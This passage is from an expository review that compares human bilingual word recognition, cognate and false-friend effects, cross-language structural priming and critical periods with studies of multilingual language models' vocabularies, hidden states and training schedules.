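A diagram of bilingual memory puts each word in one box or another. A hidden state can be shared in some directions and specific to a language in others. In a made-up space with three dimensions, let the first two represent the concept of a knife and the third represent the language:

"knife" = (3, 2, 4) and "couteau" = (3, 2, −4)

Whether the model counts as coordinate or compound depends on which test the researcher uses. A classifier can always distinguish English from French by the third number, so the model is coordinate by Basirat's test. It is compound by the test of Dumas and colleagues, because the average of the two states is (3, 2, 0), which keeps the concept intact. The cosine similarity between the states is −0.10, which suggests that they have nothing in common, but it would be 0.86 if the language values were 1 and −1, even though the concept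 would be the same.

The psychologists' distinction between form and meaning applies to models better than their separate stores do. Information about language and concept reaches the final position at different layers, and researchers can replace one without the other. Brysbaert and Duyck's objection that words in two languages may share only part of their meaning also still applies, and experiments on models have barely tested it. Dumas and colleagues chose simple concepts, and acknowledge that they didn't test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

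Words whose meanings don't match across languages could also show whether the shared space is English. French, Italian and Spanish have roughly the same distinction between a small ball ("balle", "palla", "pelota") and a large one ("ballon", "pallone", "balón"), while English uses "ball" for both. A researcher could average the states for "ballon" and "pallone", put the result into a prompt that asks for Spanish, and do the same with "balle" and "palla". If the model reaches Spanish through the English word "ball", it should lose the difference in size. If it writes "balón" for the first pair and "pelota" for the second, the shared space contains a distinction that is missing from the English word.

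## Cognates and false friends

"Winter" has the same spelling and meaning in Dutch and English, so it is a cognate. "Brand" is also spelled the same in both languages, but in Dutch it means "fire", so it is a false friend. Psychologists often use such words to test whether bilingual people activate one language while they use the other. Someone who knows only English should read "winter" about as fast as other English words of the same length and frequency. If Dutch–English bilinguals read it faster, their knowledge of Dutch must be helping.

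As with "train" and "ham", the whole experiment can take place in one language. But here the overlap is in the word itself, which allows explanations that would not work for that pair.

### How BIA+ explains both effects

The best-known explanation is BIA+ (Bilingual Interactive Activation Plus), an account of word recognition that Dijkstra and van Heuven proposed in *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system* (2002). It makes the assumption that Brysbaert and Duyck later defended, of a single store of words that readers can't search one language at a time. *Bilingual word recognition beyond orthography* (2002), a commentary on the proposal, already described this assumption as widely accepted. Recognition works roughly as follows:

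1. The letters on the page activate every stored word that resembles them, in either language.
2. A word that the reader has met often has a higher resting activation, so it has a head start.
3. Activation spreads from spellings to sounds and meanings, and back again.
4. Words with similar spellings compete until one wins.
5. A separate decision system uses the result to choose a response, such as pressing a key for "yes".

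Each word also activates a label for its language, but the label becomes active only after the word does, which is too late to prevent words in the other language from becoming active.

When a Dutch-English bilingual reads "winter", the Dutch and English words lead to the same meaning. The meaning sends activation back to the spelling, so the person recognises the word sooner. "Brand" activates two entries with the same spelling but different meanings, and the competition between them takes time.

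False friends don't always slow people down, and BIA+ can explain this in several ways. Someone reading Dutch may have met the English word "brand" too rarely for it to compete. The sentence may favour one meaning. Or the decision system may respond before the competition ends, because the letters are familiar enough to be judged a word whichever meaning wins.

*Cross-lingual priming of cognates and interlingual homographs from L2 to L1* shows that the effect of cognates depends on the task. 106 Dutch–English bilinguals read English sentences and, about 15 minutes later, judged whether pairs of Dutch words had related meanings, such as "angel" (an insect's sting) and "wesp" (wasp). Cognates gave them no advantage, although people usually respond faster to cognates when they only have to decide whether a string of letters is a word. The participants were about 65 milliseconds slower and 9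 percentage points less accurate for false friends than for words with no overlap.

The study's explanation is that a familiar spelling is enough to identify a word, but people have to settle on one meaning before they can compare it with another. Even cognates rarely match completely in meaning. Dutch has the word "alarm", for instance, but Dutch speakers call an alarm clock a "wekker". Half of the false friends had appeared in the English sentences, and people were 16 milliseconds slower for those than for the rest. So false friends might slow people down less in an experiment that uses only Dutch.

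### English and French relatives of Dutch words

In 2002, Janet van Hell and Ton Dijkstra tested whether a weaker language affects a stronger one. They recruited 19 Dutch students who had taken English and French throughout secondary school, without telling them that the experiment involved either language. The students saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a Dutch word. Twenty of the words resembled their English translations ("bakker", baker), 20 resembled their French translations ("meubel", *meuble*, a piece of furniture) and 40 resembled neither ("tuin", garden). Another 60 strings were Dutch words with one letter changed.

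The students recognised the English cognates 30 milliseconds faster than the words with no overlap. The 10-millisecond difference for the French cognates was not significant. Van Hell and Dijkstra then tested 24 people with better French, who were faster for both kinds of cognate. Both groups saw the same French cognates, so if those words were easier for some reason unrelated to French, the first group should have benefited as well.

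In *Second language knowledge can influence native language performance in exclusively native contexts*, Pelzl, Jończyk and van Hell (2024) repeated the first of these tests online, using the same words, with 96 Dutch–English bilinguals. The table gives the average response times.

| Type of Dutch word | Original (19 people) | Replication (96 people) |
|---|---|---|
| English cognate | 499 ms | 577 ms |
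| French cognate | 519 ms | 611 ms |
| No overlap | 529 ms | 630 ms |

The advantage for English cognates grew to 53 milliseconds. People responded more slowly online, but the advantage was also larger as a share of response time (8% compared with 6%). They also made fewer errors on English cognates (1.6%) than on words with no overlap (6.5%).

The 19-millisecond advantage for French cognates was not significant once the analysis allowed for differences between words as well as between people. Only 23 of the 96 participants reported knowing any French, and Pelzl and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on participants' proficiency in French. If the advantage is real, it may come from some other property of the words, and a similar property could account for a small part of the English effect.

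The replication is also a less convincing test of whether a weaker language can affect a stronger one. In a separate vocabulary test, its participants recognised English words as fast as Dutch ones, whereas the students in the original experiment were 79 milliseconds slower in English. When the researchers asked afterwards, a third of the participants said they had noticed themselves thinking in English, at least to some degree. The participants may have been in a slightly bilingual frame of mind, partly because the website showed them a short message in English while it loaded. Still, there is solid evidence that people who know English respond faster to Dutch words that resemble their English translations.

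### Meeting a word in two languages

A simpler explanation is that bilingual people meet cognates more often. Experimenters usually match "winter" and "prison" for frequency in English. But what may matter to a Dutch–English reader is the total:

total frequency = frequency in English + frequency in Dutch

Dutch speakers who read English have seen "winter" in both languages but "prison" only in English. People recognise words faster when they have seen them more often, so these readers should recognise "winter" faster even if their Dutch is completely inactive. Psychologists call this the cumulative frequency hypothesis. If it is right, the cognate effect is a kind of inherited structure, because years of reading Dutch have strengthened a word that also exists in English. Van Hell and Dijkstra argued against it, saying that frequency isn't enough to explain the effect and that people store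 cognates in a special way.

Winther, Matusevych and Pickering (2021), in *Cumulative frequency can explain cognate facilitation in language models*, tested the hypothesis on LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained the models on English together with Dutch or Norwegian, and gave each spelling one entry in the vocabulary, whichever language it came from. They then measured surprisal on sentences from two reading experiments, such as "The residents dislike the winter" and "The residents dislike the prison". (In *Can learning explain cognate effects in bilingual comprehension and production?*, the same researchers take up the idea of Costa and colleagues that learning could explain cognate effects too.)

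A model trained only on English showed no cognate effect. Of six kinds of bilingual model, two consistently showed lower surprisal for cognates than for controls. Both were trained on Dutch or Norwegian first, and on more of it than English. Mixing the languages changed how frequent cognates were relative to their controls. Dutch–English cognates were typically about 1.9 times as frequent as their controls in the English text, but about 4.5 times as frequent in a mixture that was three-quarters Dutch. When the analysis included total frequency, whether a word was a cognate no longer predicted its surprisal.

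Frequency can't be the whole explanation even in these models. One of the two models that showed the effect had a counterpart trained on the same sentences in shuffled order, which showed no effect despite identical word counts. The effect was larger in models that were worse at English, which fits the finding that less proficient people benefit more from cognates. Winther and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't build a model in which cognates have a special status, so they couldn't compare the two explanations directly.

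False friends should help separate them. A Dutch–English reader meets the spelling "brand" in both languages, just as she does "winter". If only the number of encounters with a spelling mattered, false friends would be easier to read than ordinary words, but people do not find them easier.

### Four vocabularies for the same two languages

Škrjanec and colleagues tested both cognates and false friends in the Dutch–English models mentioned earlier. The models used the GPT-2 small architecture and were trained on about 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. The researchers listed 2,806 words that have the same spelling and meaning in both languages and 511 that share only their spelling. They left out words such as "monster", which has its English meaning in Dutch but can also mean "sample".

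A model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. If "winter" has one entry, Dutch and English sentences train the same embedding. If it has two, the program that prepares the text chooses the entry that matches the language of the sentence, so each embedding is trained on only one language. The researchers trained four models, each with a different vocabulary. In all four vocabularies, the two languages shared entries for punctuation and names.

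| Vocabulary | Words that share an entry | Cognates against controls | False friends against controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | All words with the same spelling | Lower surprisal | Lower surprisal |
| Cognates only | Cognates | Lower surprisal | No reliable difference |
| False friends only | False friends | No reliable difference | Lower surprisal |
| Minimal overlap | None | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

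The cognate sentences were in English and came from an experiment in which Dutch–English bilinguals read the cognates faster. The false-friend sentences, such as "De beelden van de brand zullen hen..." (The images of the fire will... them), were in Dutch, and "kogel" (bullet) was the control for "brand". In that experiment, people read false friends and controls at about the same speed.

A word was easier for the models to predict when the two languages shared one entry for it, whether or not it meant the same thing in both. With a shared entry, cognates had a surprisal about 1 bit lower than controls and false friends about 2.6 bits lower, which makes them roughly two and six times as probable. The models' later layers also didn't separate the meanings of false friends very well. The researchers compared the hidden states for each word in 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences, and the states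 were more alike across languages when the word had one entry, regardless of whether its meaning was the same.

GPT-2 uses the same embedding to read a token and to predict it. Each time "winter" appears in a Dutch sentence, training adjusts the embedding so that the model predicts the word better in similar contexts. Some of what the model learns, for instance that "winter" is a noun and fairly common, presumably helps in English too. "Prison" gets no such extra training because it isn't a Dutch word.

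Škrjanec and colleagues conclude that frequency drives most of the effect, but their statistical analysis is less decisive than the comparison between vocabularies. Controlling for frequency in both languages reduced the advantage of false friends by just over half, from about 2.6 bits to about 1.2, and the remaining advantage just missed significance (p = 0.06). The controls had a frequency of zero in the other language by definition, so the analysis could hardly distinguish the effect of being in both languages from that of being frequent in both.

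For cognates, frequency in English explained most of the advantage, and frequency in Dutch added nothing. Sharing entries between the languages must also have contributed, because the models with separate entries for cognates had the same English training text, with the same word frequencies, and showed no reliable advantage. The effects of the two frequencies are hard to separate because words that are common in one language, especially cognates, also tend to be common in the other.

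The order of training may help explain why false friends gained more than cognates, though the two tests also used different sentences. English came last in each round, and the models ended each round with good predictions for English and poor ones for Dutch. When the researchers tested "brand" in Dutch, the models had therefore recently trained on it in English sentences, but they had not done so with "kogel".

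Only the vocabulary in which cognates alone shared an entry matched the human results, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers specified in advance which words were cognates, and they point out that people can't come to read cognates faster that way. The human results also showed no effect for false friends. A model with separate entries for the Dutch and English "brand" will tend to reproduce that result because it doesn't encode that the two are spelled the same.

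The models also couldn't show the interference that BIA+ describes, in which competition starts when the reader sees the letters. Surprisal depends on the probability the model assigned to the word before processing it, so it can't include any difficulty that the word itself causes. Škrjanec and colleagues make the related suggestion that surprisal in such neutral sentences mostly reflects how well a model predicts a spelling, with little competition between meanings.

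### False friends in larger models

In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) asked five larger models whether the two words in a pair meant the same thing. They collected 420 pairs each for English-Spanish, English-French and English-German. The prompts included eight solved examples. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

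| Model | Cognates | Translations with different spellings | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 94.6% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.2% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.0% |

Llama-2 scored 83% on cognates and 55% on false friends. BLOOMZ looks excellent at false friends, but it answered "different" to almost everything.

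These models are old and fairly small, the newest from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the pattern of errors is still informative. When the two spellings were identical, the four models other than BLOOMZ got every cognate right and at most 9% of the false friends. A program that answered "same" whenever it saw the same word twice would score about the same. The paper's sample prompt even includes "Sensitive" and "Sensitive" as a solved example of two words that mean different things. When the spellings differed slightly, as with "blank" and the Spanish "blanco" (target), the models got between 24% and 85% of the false friends right.

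The models did not show the same weakness when they had to choose between two definitions of a single word, such as "pregnant" and "embarrassed" for the Spanish "embarazada". Llama-3.1 scored 73.5% on Spanish cognates, 74.3% on words with no overlap and 72.3% on false friends. Tanwar and colleagues also found that knowing the meanings of both words in a pair did not predict whether a model would compare them correctly. The models may therefore have answered the first test from the spelling without using the meanings at all, so their poor scores don't show that they had confused the meanings of "gift" in English and German (where it means "poison").

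In a third test, Tanwar and colleagues put false friends into sentences in the other language, such as "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child", where the Spanish word means a ball but the sentence suggests a balloon. Llama-3.1 gave the French, German and Spanish words the meaning of their English lookalikes in 60% to 69% of cases, which the researchers take as evidence that the model used the context. But when they put English words into French, German and Spanish sentences, the model still chose the English meaning 62% of the time, although the context now favoured the non-English meaning. A general preference for English meanings would explain both results.

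Comparisons between types of word have a further problem, which the researchers' own measurements reveal. They calculated how many tokens the words in each pair share:

overlap = number of tokens in both words / number of tokens in either word

If a tokeniser stores "blank" as one token and splits "blanco" into "blan" and "co", the two words have a token overlap of zero, even though they share their first four letters. An identical pair such as "gift" and "gift" has an overlap of 1. For English and Spanish, the average overlap was 0.40 for false friends, 0.22 for cognates and 0.01 for words with different spellings. A difference in the models' scores for cognates and false friends could therefore come partly from the tokeniser.

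### Separating co-activation from the vocabulary

Psychologists want to find out whether a bilingual person has one mental entry for "winter" or two. In a language model, the tokeniser settles this before training begins, and a researcher can look up the answer. Most multilingual models work like the full-overlap vocabulary, with one token for a given string of letters in every language. Minor details such as capitalisation can change this. German capitalises its nouns, so "Gift" (poison) and the English "gift" may have different tokens. A cognate effect that indicates co-activation in a person may therefore only reflect the choice of vocabulary in a model.

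A useful control would be to give a single entry to two words that have nothing in common, such as the Dutch "tuin" (garden) and the English "prison". If "prison" then becomes easier for the model to predict, sharing an entry is enough to produce the advantage, even for unrelated words. To test the effect of frequency, researchers could remove Dutch sentences that contain "winter" until its total count across both languages matches the count of "prison" in English. They would need to train several copies of each model from different random starting points, because Škrjanec and colleagues used only one.

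Cognates that share no tokens would provide another test. "Bakker" and "baker" look alike to a person, but a tokeniser may give them separate entries. If "baker" still had an advantage after researchers matched the frequencies, a shared entry couldn't be the cause. Finding no advantage would be less informative, because a model that reads tokens may never learn how similar the two spellings are. A model that reads individual letters would be a fairer comparison with people.

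To find interference from false friends, researchers should measure how the model predicts the words that follow them. Suppose a Dutch sentence contains "brand" (fire), and the researcher measures the surprisal of "logo", which is also a Dutch word, later in the sentence. If "logo" is less surprising after "brand" than after "kogel" (bullet), and a model trained only on Dutch doesn't show this difference, then the English meaning of "brand" is probably active. The researcher can then repeat the test on a model with separate vocabulary entries for the Dutch and English "brand". If the effect appears only when the two words share an entry, it is still co-activation, because an English meaning is affecting how the model continues a Dutch sentence. However, a different tokeniser would remove it.

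## Shared grammar and the order in which languages are learned

With cognates, it is hard to tell whether two languages share more than a string of letters. Grammar avoids much of this problem. The Spanish "El camión es perseguido por el taxi" and the English "The truck is chased by the taxi" have only one word in common, but both are passives. If hearing a passive in one language makes bilingual speakers more likely to use a passive in the other, the languages probably share something about the construction.

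*Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?* (Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp, 2004) tested this question with a game in which Spanish–English bilinguals described cards to each other. People used English passives considerably more often when they had just heard a Spanish passive, an effect psychologists call structural priming.

The usual explanation is that bilinguals store one representation of the passive for both languages. Hearing a Spanish passive activates it, which makes the English passive easier to choose. But the listener may instead have silently translated the Spanish sentence and been primed by the English passive in the translation. Or the Spanish sentence may have drawn attention to the thing acted on (the truck), and English speakers usually need a passive to mention the truck first.

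German passives can help to separate these explanations. "Der Lastwagen wird vom Taxi verfolgt" also starts with the truck, but its main verb comes at the end. If translation or attention were responsible for the priming, this sentence should prime English passives as well as a Spanish one does. In *Shared Syntactic Representations in Bilinguals*, Bernolet, Hartsuiker and Pickering cite an earlier German–English experiment as a sign that bilinguals may store the German and English passives separately because their word orders differ. Based on their own five experiments on relative clauses in Dutch, English and German, they argue that repeated word order matters for priming. If they are right, Spanish–English bilinguals use the same fairly specific sentence pattern in both languages.

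Priming also occurs when people only read. *Syntactic priming in German–English bilinguals during sentence comprehension* reports that people read English sentences faster after a sentence with the same structure, whether that sentence was in English or German. Repeating a structure across the two languages also reduced activity in the brain regions that responded to sentences. Readers don't choose a construction, so copying a conversation partner can't explain these results. The two languages could still use different neurons within the same brain regions, since each region contains a huge number of them.

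### Models with a known language history

In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce eight human experiments in multilingual models. One experiment used pairs such as "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" and "The cook shows the boxer a hat". Nearly all the models gave the "to" version a higher probability after a Dutch sentence of the same type. Across the experiments, this priming effect was stronger when the second sentence was in English than when the first one was.

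People show a similar asymmetry. Psychologists usually attribute it to the order of learning and say that a first language primes a second more strongly than the reverse. But nearly all the participants in these experiments learned English second, so priming from the first language to the second was also priming into English. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of learning order from any effect of English itself.

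*On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained 16 small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters. Each model learned English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. For the first half of training, every model saw only one language. In the second half, eight models saw an equal mix of both languages and the other eight saw only the new one. The researchers trained every pair in both orders, so English was the first language for some models and the second for others.

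They measured priming with sentences from five human experiments. A long sentence always has a tiny probability, so they compared it with the alternative that means the same thing:

P_N(passive | prime) = P(passive | prime) / [P(passive | prime) + P(active | prime)]

In an invented example, a model gives "The truck is chased by the taxi" a probability of 2 in a trillion after a Spanish passive sentence, and "The taxi chases the truck" 8 in a trillion. The score is 2/(2 + 8), or 0.20. If the probabilities after a Spanish active sentence are 1 and 9 in a trillion, the score is 0.10, and the priming effect is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.

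In the models whose training ended with a mix of languages, priming from the first language to the second was significant in every experiment when the second language was English. When English came first, priming was significant for Dutch sentences like the one about the hat and for Greek passives, but not for Dutch possessives or Spanish passives. The priming was from the first language to the second in both cases, so the order of learning can't explain the difference.

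Arnett and colleagues suggest that priming into English is stronger because English relies heavily on word order, whereas Polish and Greek mark who did what with word endings and have freer word order. Korean is similar to Polish and Greek, and one pair of human studies found priming from Korean to English but not from English to Korean.

They also acknowledge that the Dutch text may have contained some English, which would be a less interesting explanation. During the first half of training, when neither model was supposed to have seen its second language, the Dutch-first model's predictions for English improved faster than the English-first model's predictions for Dutch. Extra English could have strengthened priming into English. Until someone repeats the experiment with cleaner text, the results show only that the standard explanation of the human asymmetry is unproven, not that word order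 is the cause.

Priming was less robust for Polish and Greek than for Dutch and Spanish. The gap was clearest in the models that switched completely to a second language. These models became much worse at predicting the first language, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Priming still survived in all the Dutch and Spanish models, but it mostly disappeared for Polish and Greek.

The Dutch results are hard to compare with the rest because the Dutch sentences tested different constructions, while the other three languages were all tested on passives. Greek, unlike English, forms the passive with a verb ending. It also has its own alphabet, so it shares almost no tokens with English. Polish uses the Latin alphabet and forms its passive much as English does, but it also showed weaker priming than Spanish, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

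Priming appeared quickly in the English–Dutch model whose training ended with a mix of both languages. There was none before the Dutch text began, but the effect was stable after only 4.9 million tokens of Dutch. In *Beetle*, Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026) later found priming between Dutch and English possessives in models with five different training schedules and two sizes of training set, although one of the ten results just missed significance. With the smaller set, a matching first sentence made the second about three to four times as probable in the schedules with the most English, and about 1.8 times as probable in the two with the least. At that scale, the amount of the second language a model had seen may therefore have affected how strongly the languages were connected.

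### Grammatical features shared by many languages

A priming effect suggests that two languages share something, but doesn't show what. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for what is shared inside Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B.

Single numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. In one small model, for example, the same number responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Qian and Scherrer used, rewrites the hidden state *x* as a sum of directions that are easier to interpret:

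*x* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*v*ᵢ + error

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder learns to keep the error small while using as few features as possible for each state. A feature may then correspond to something recognisable, such as a plural noun.

Brinkmann and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of each model in four steps:

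1. They trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as gender, number and tense, from hidden states in up to 23 languages. Each classifier handled one property in one language.
2. They estimated how much each feature influenced each classifier, by multiplying the change in the feature by the slope of the classifier's score.
3. They kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier and compared them across languages.
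4. They removed features and tested the classifiers again.

For some properties, up to half of the influential features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set accounted for most of the drop.

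This ablation shows which features the researchers' classifiers rely on, but the models may rely on different ones. The researchers therefore also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising one feature was often enough to change, for example, a present-tense translation into the past tense, and it rarely altered other grammatical properties. But they often had to raise the feature well above its natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the models' translations.

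The autoencoders may also exaggerate how much is shared. They were trained mostly on English text, so training was unlikely to produce a feature that is useful only for, say, Finnish cases. The researchers checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct hidden states in other languages, but a good reconstruction might still miss small distinctions. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of tool to find features tied to one language, so shared and language-specific features can exist together.

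A shared feature also doesn't show that the model learned it in one language and reused it in another. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, report similar features in models trained separately, each on a single language. Those models couldn't have influenced each other, so the similarity presumably comes from the languages or from how such models learn.

### Using priming to check claims about features

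Priming tests the model's own predictions and requires no classifier, autoencoder or choice of layer. Researchers can also give the same sentences to people. But priming can't rule out translation, because a Spanish passive would still prime an English one if the model converted every Spanish sentence into English internally. Every model that Arnett and colleagues trained had English as one of its languages, so their results can't distinguish shared grammar from translation into English. A model trained only on Spanish and Dutch could show whether languages share grammar when no English is available.

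Feature analysis can locate what the languages share, and researchers can then change it. However, the result depends on tools that the researchers trained themselves, such as autoencoders, which may show a shared feature that the model doesn't have. Psychologists rely on priming because they can't look inside the brain directly. Priming is useful for models too, because it can be measured without examining their internals, so an autoencoder's error can't produce a priming effect.

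So far, the two methods have tested different things. Arnett and colleagues studied whole constructions, while Brinkmann and colleagues studied properties such as number and tense, which usually appear in a word's form. For a direct check, researchers could find a feature that is active for passives in both Spanish and English. They would remove it only while the model reads the first sentence, so that the model could still use it to predict the English sentence that follows. They would then measure priming from Spanish and, as a comparison, from English.

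If the feature represents a shared passive, removing it should weaken priming after both Spanish and English sentences. If priming weakens only after Spanish sentences, the feature matters mainly for Spanish, even though it is active in both languages. If priming does not change, the model can recognise passives with this feature, but priming depends on something else. Removing random features would again serve as a control.

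### First language and strongest language

Arnett and colleagues deliberately gave their models a first language. Most large models don't have one in that sense, yet researchers often call English the models' native language. The term is confusing even when applied to people, because the language someone learned first is often also their strongest.

Heritage speakers are an exception. They learn a minority language at home and later become stronger in the language of the wider community. *Language dominance and order of acquisition affect auditory translation priming* (Soo and Monahan, 2022) tested 108 people who had learned Cantonese first and then English, at average ages of 1.6 and 4.4 years. By the time of the study, 72 were stronger in English and 36 in Cantonese, according to a questionnaire about their language history, use and attitudes. Participants heard a word in one language and,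 half a second later, either its translation or an unrelated word, and decided whether the second item was a real word. The table shows how much faster they responded to translations than to unrelated words.

| Stronger language | Cantonese, then English | English, then Cantonese |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | 178 ms | 27 ms (not significant) |
| English | 140 ms | 166 ms |

Both groups had learned Cantonese first, so the order of learning alone can't explain why only one of them showed priming from English to Cantonese. A stronger language seems to prime a weaker one more effectively. Soo and Monahan conclude that order matters too, since the heritage speakers showed priming in both directions and the difference between the two directions was only marginal. This evidence is weaker, because the heritage speakers still understood Cantonese fairly well and may just have been more balanced in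 the two languages.

When researchers call a model English-centric, they combine even more things:

| What favours English | Closest human counterpart | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw English first | Age of learning | Present the same texts in a different order |
| Most of the text is English | Exposure and use | Change the proportions but not the order |
| The tokeniser keeps English words whole | None | Use a tokeniser that splits both languages equally |
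| Later fine-tuning is mostly in English | Schooling or work in that language | Fine-tune copies of the model in different languages |

Llama-2 had no separate English stage in its training, but its Japanese adaptation, Swallow, did, so English words in the middle layers of these two models could have different causes. Fine-tuning may matter less for this signal, since Bayazit and colleagues got similar results before and after it.

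The 285 bilingual models of Salhan and colleagues control some of these factors. English is always the second language, the first is one of 21 others, and the tokenisers compress both languages equally. But the five training schedules vary the amount of English as well as the order in which the languages are introduced. English makes up half of the text in the balanced schedule, which includes it from the beginning, and only 10% in the schedule that introduces it last. On small training sets, the balanced models scored an average of 61.6% on a test of English grammar where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on the best of the other schedules scored 56.3%, as expected given that they had seen less than half as much English.

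In a different test, Salhan and colleagues used each model's surprisal to predict how long people looked at words when reading English as a second language. Models that learned English later generally predicted this better than the balanced models, especially for Dutch and German readers, even though the balanced models were better at English. They trained only one model per setting, so small differences between schedules may be due to chance.

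### Learning a language late

People who start a second language after early childhood usually find it harder to learn and become less proficient. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, but children can. Some Koreans adopted by French families as children no longer recognised Korean as adults, though they had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Researchers call the early years a critical period and disagree about its cause. It could be a biological change in the brain, or a first language could become harder to modify because the learner knows it so well.

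Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the second explanation with language models, which don't mature biologically. They trained some models on two languages together and others on one language followed by the other, with equal amounts of text. The models that started their second language late learned it as well as the others, or better, but forgot their first language once it stopped appearing in training. Both results are the opposite of what happens in human adults.

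The researchers then made the models less flexible, using a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the model learns its second language, training minimises

loss = error on the second language + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's parameters, θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on the first language, and *F*ᵢ is how important it was for that language. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is larger for changes to important parameters. Models trained with the penalty retained their first language better and learned the second less well, as people do.

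These results contradict the claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period just from experience. As Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, they are only weak evidence that the human critical period is biological, because people and these models differ in many other ways. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) have begun to study how the penalty affects hidden states when a tiny model learns German or Finnish after English, but they trained only one model per condition.

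A model's first language is therefore not protected in the way an adult's is. If training switches completely to another language, the most recent language has the advantage. Developers who adapt an English model to another language often keep some English in the training data, as Swallow's did. This may be why such models still know English, so it would be a mistake to treat their English as a fixed native language.

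### Learning two languages together

Most large models are trained on a mix of languages from the start. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* that such models first learn the languages separately and then gradually align them. The alignment was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models. The researchers also put components of the finished model's hidden states into a half-trained one and found that the bilingual components matter for performance.

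*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail. The model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese. At each of six points in training, the researchers trained a new sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once. For every feature, the researchers collected up to 50 texts that activated it most. They labeled the feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of those texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

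Most features responded to both English and Japanese at first, but only because they responded to more or less random fragments. By step 10,000, more of them responded to only one language, such as a feature for the English word "known" and another for the Japanese word for "equipment". By the end, features that responded to both languages had become more common again, and they now had recognizable meanings, such as one that responded to passages in either language that define a term.

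The apparent stage of separate languages could just be a stage of learning words before meanings, which would happen in a model with one language too. Inaba and colleagues also found that features for particular tokens came before features for concepts. A feature that responds only to "known" can't respond to Japanese text, so it counts as English by definition.

The timing is also closer to that in other studies than the word "later" suggests. Step 10,000 is about 1% of the way through training, or roughly 17 billion tokens if every step used the same amount of text. The nine-language model of Körner, Matveev and colleagues started to translate dissimilar words after about 11 billion tokens. In the models of Arnett and colleagues, which were already proficient in one language, priming appeared after fewer than 5 million tokens of the second. How long two languages stay separate probably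 depends on what the model has already learned and on how researchers measure separation, so it isn't a fixed stage of development.

Bilingual children hear sentences that combine both languages, which most of this training text leaves out. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), by Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn, tests whether such sentences help models. They trained small models on 100 million tokens of English and either Dutch or Chinese, and replaced about 10% of the words with translations. The replacement rate stayed constant for some models. For others it started high and fell to zero, because children switch less as they become more proficient. They also varied which words could be replaced, allowing either any word or only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

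The researchers tested alignment by giving each model an English sentence and checking whether its closest match among 1,000 candidates was the correct translation. For Dutch, the match was correct 13.9% of the time without mixed sentences and 30.5% with a constant rate of random replacement. For Chinese, accuracy fell from 5.6% to below 3%, and scores on Chinese tests without further training fell by about four percentage points. The models' representations of Chinese words and their English translations became more similar, but so did those of unrelated word pairs, which is why the similarity didn't help.

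The distance between English and Chinese may partly explain this. But Huang and colleagues built their dictionaries from limited text, and errors may have been more common for Chinese. They also made replacements without considering what a speaker would be trying to say, whereas parents often switch languages on purpose, for instance to explain a new word.

The schedule modelled on children did worse than the constant one at matching English and Dutch sentences, scoring 20.2% against 30.5% when any word could be replaced. A child switches less because she has learned the words she was missing, but the schedule reduced switching at fixed times, whatever the models had learned. The result therefore isn't evidence that children would benefit from more switching later on.

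## Bilingual neurons and language-specific units in models

Psychologists can rarely record from single neurons in a human brain. But surgeons sometimes place thin electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where seizures begin, and these patients can agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. In *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (*Cell*, 2026), Xinyuan Yan and colleagues recorded from bilingual patients to find out whether a word and its translation produce the same response in the same neurons.

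### Recordings from four bilingual people

As Yan explains in *The tower that never fell* (2026), the four patients had learned both English and Spanish at around age four or five and used both every day with equal ease. The electrodes were in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain best known for its role in memory, but which also responds to the meanings of words.

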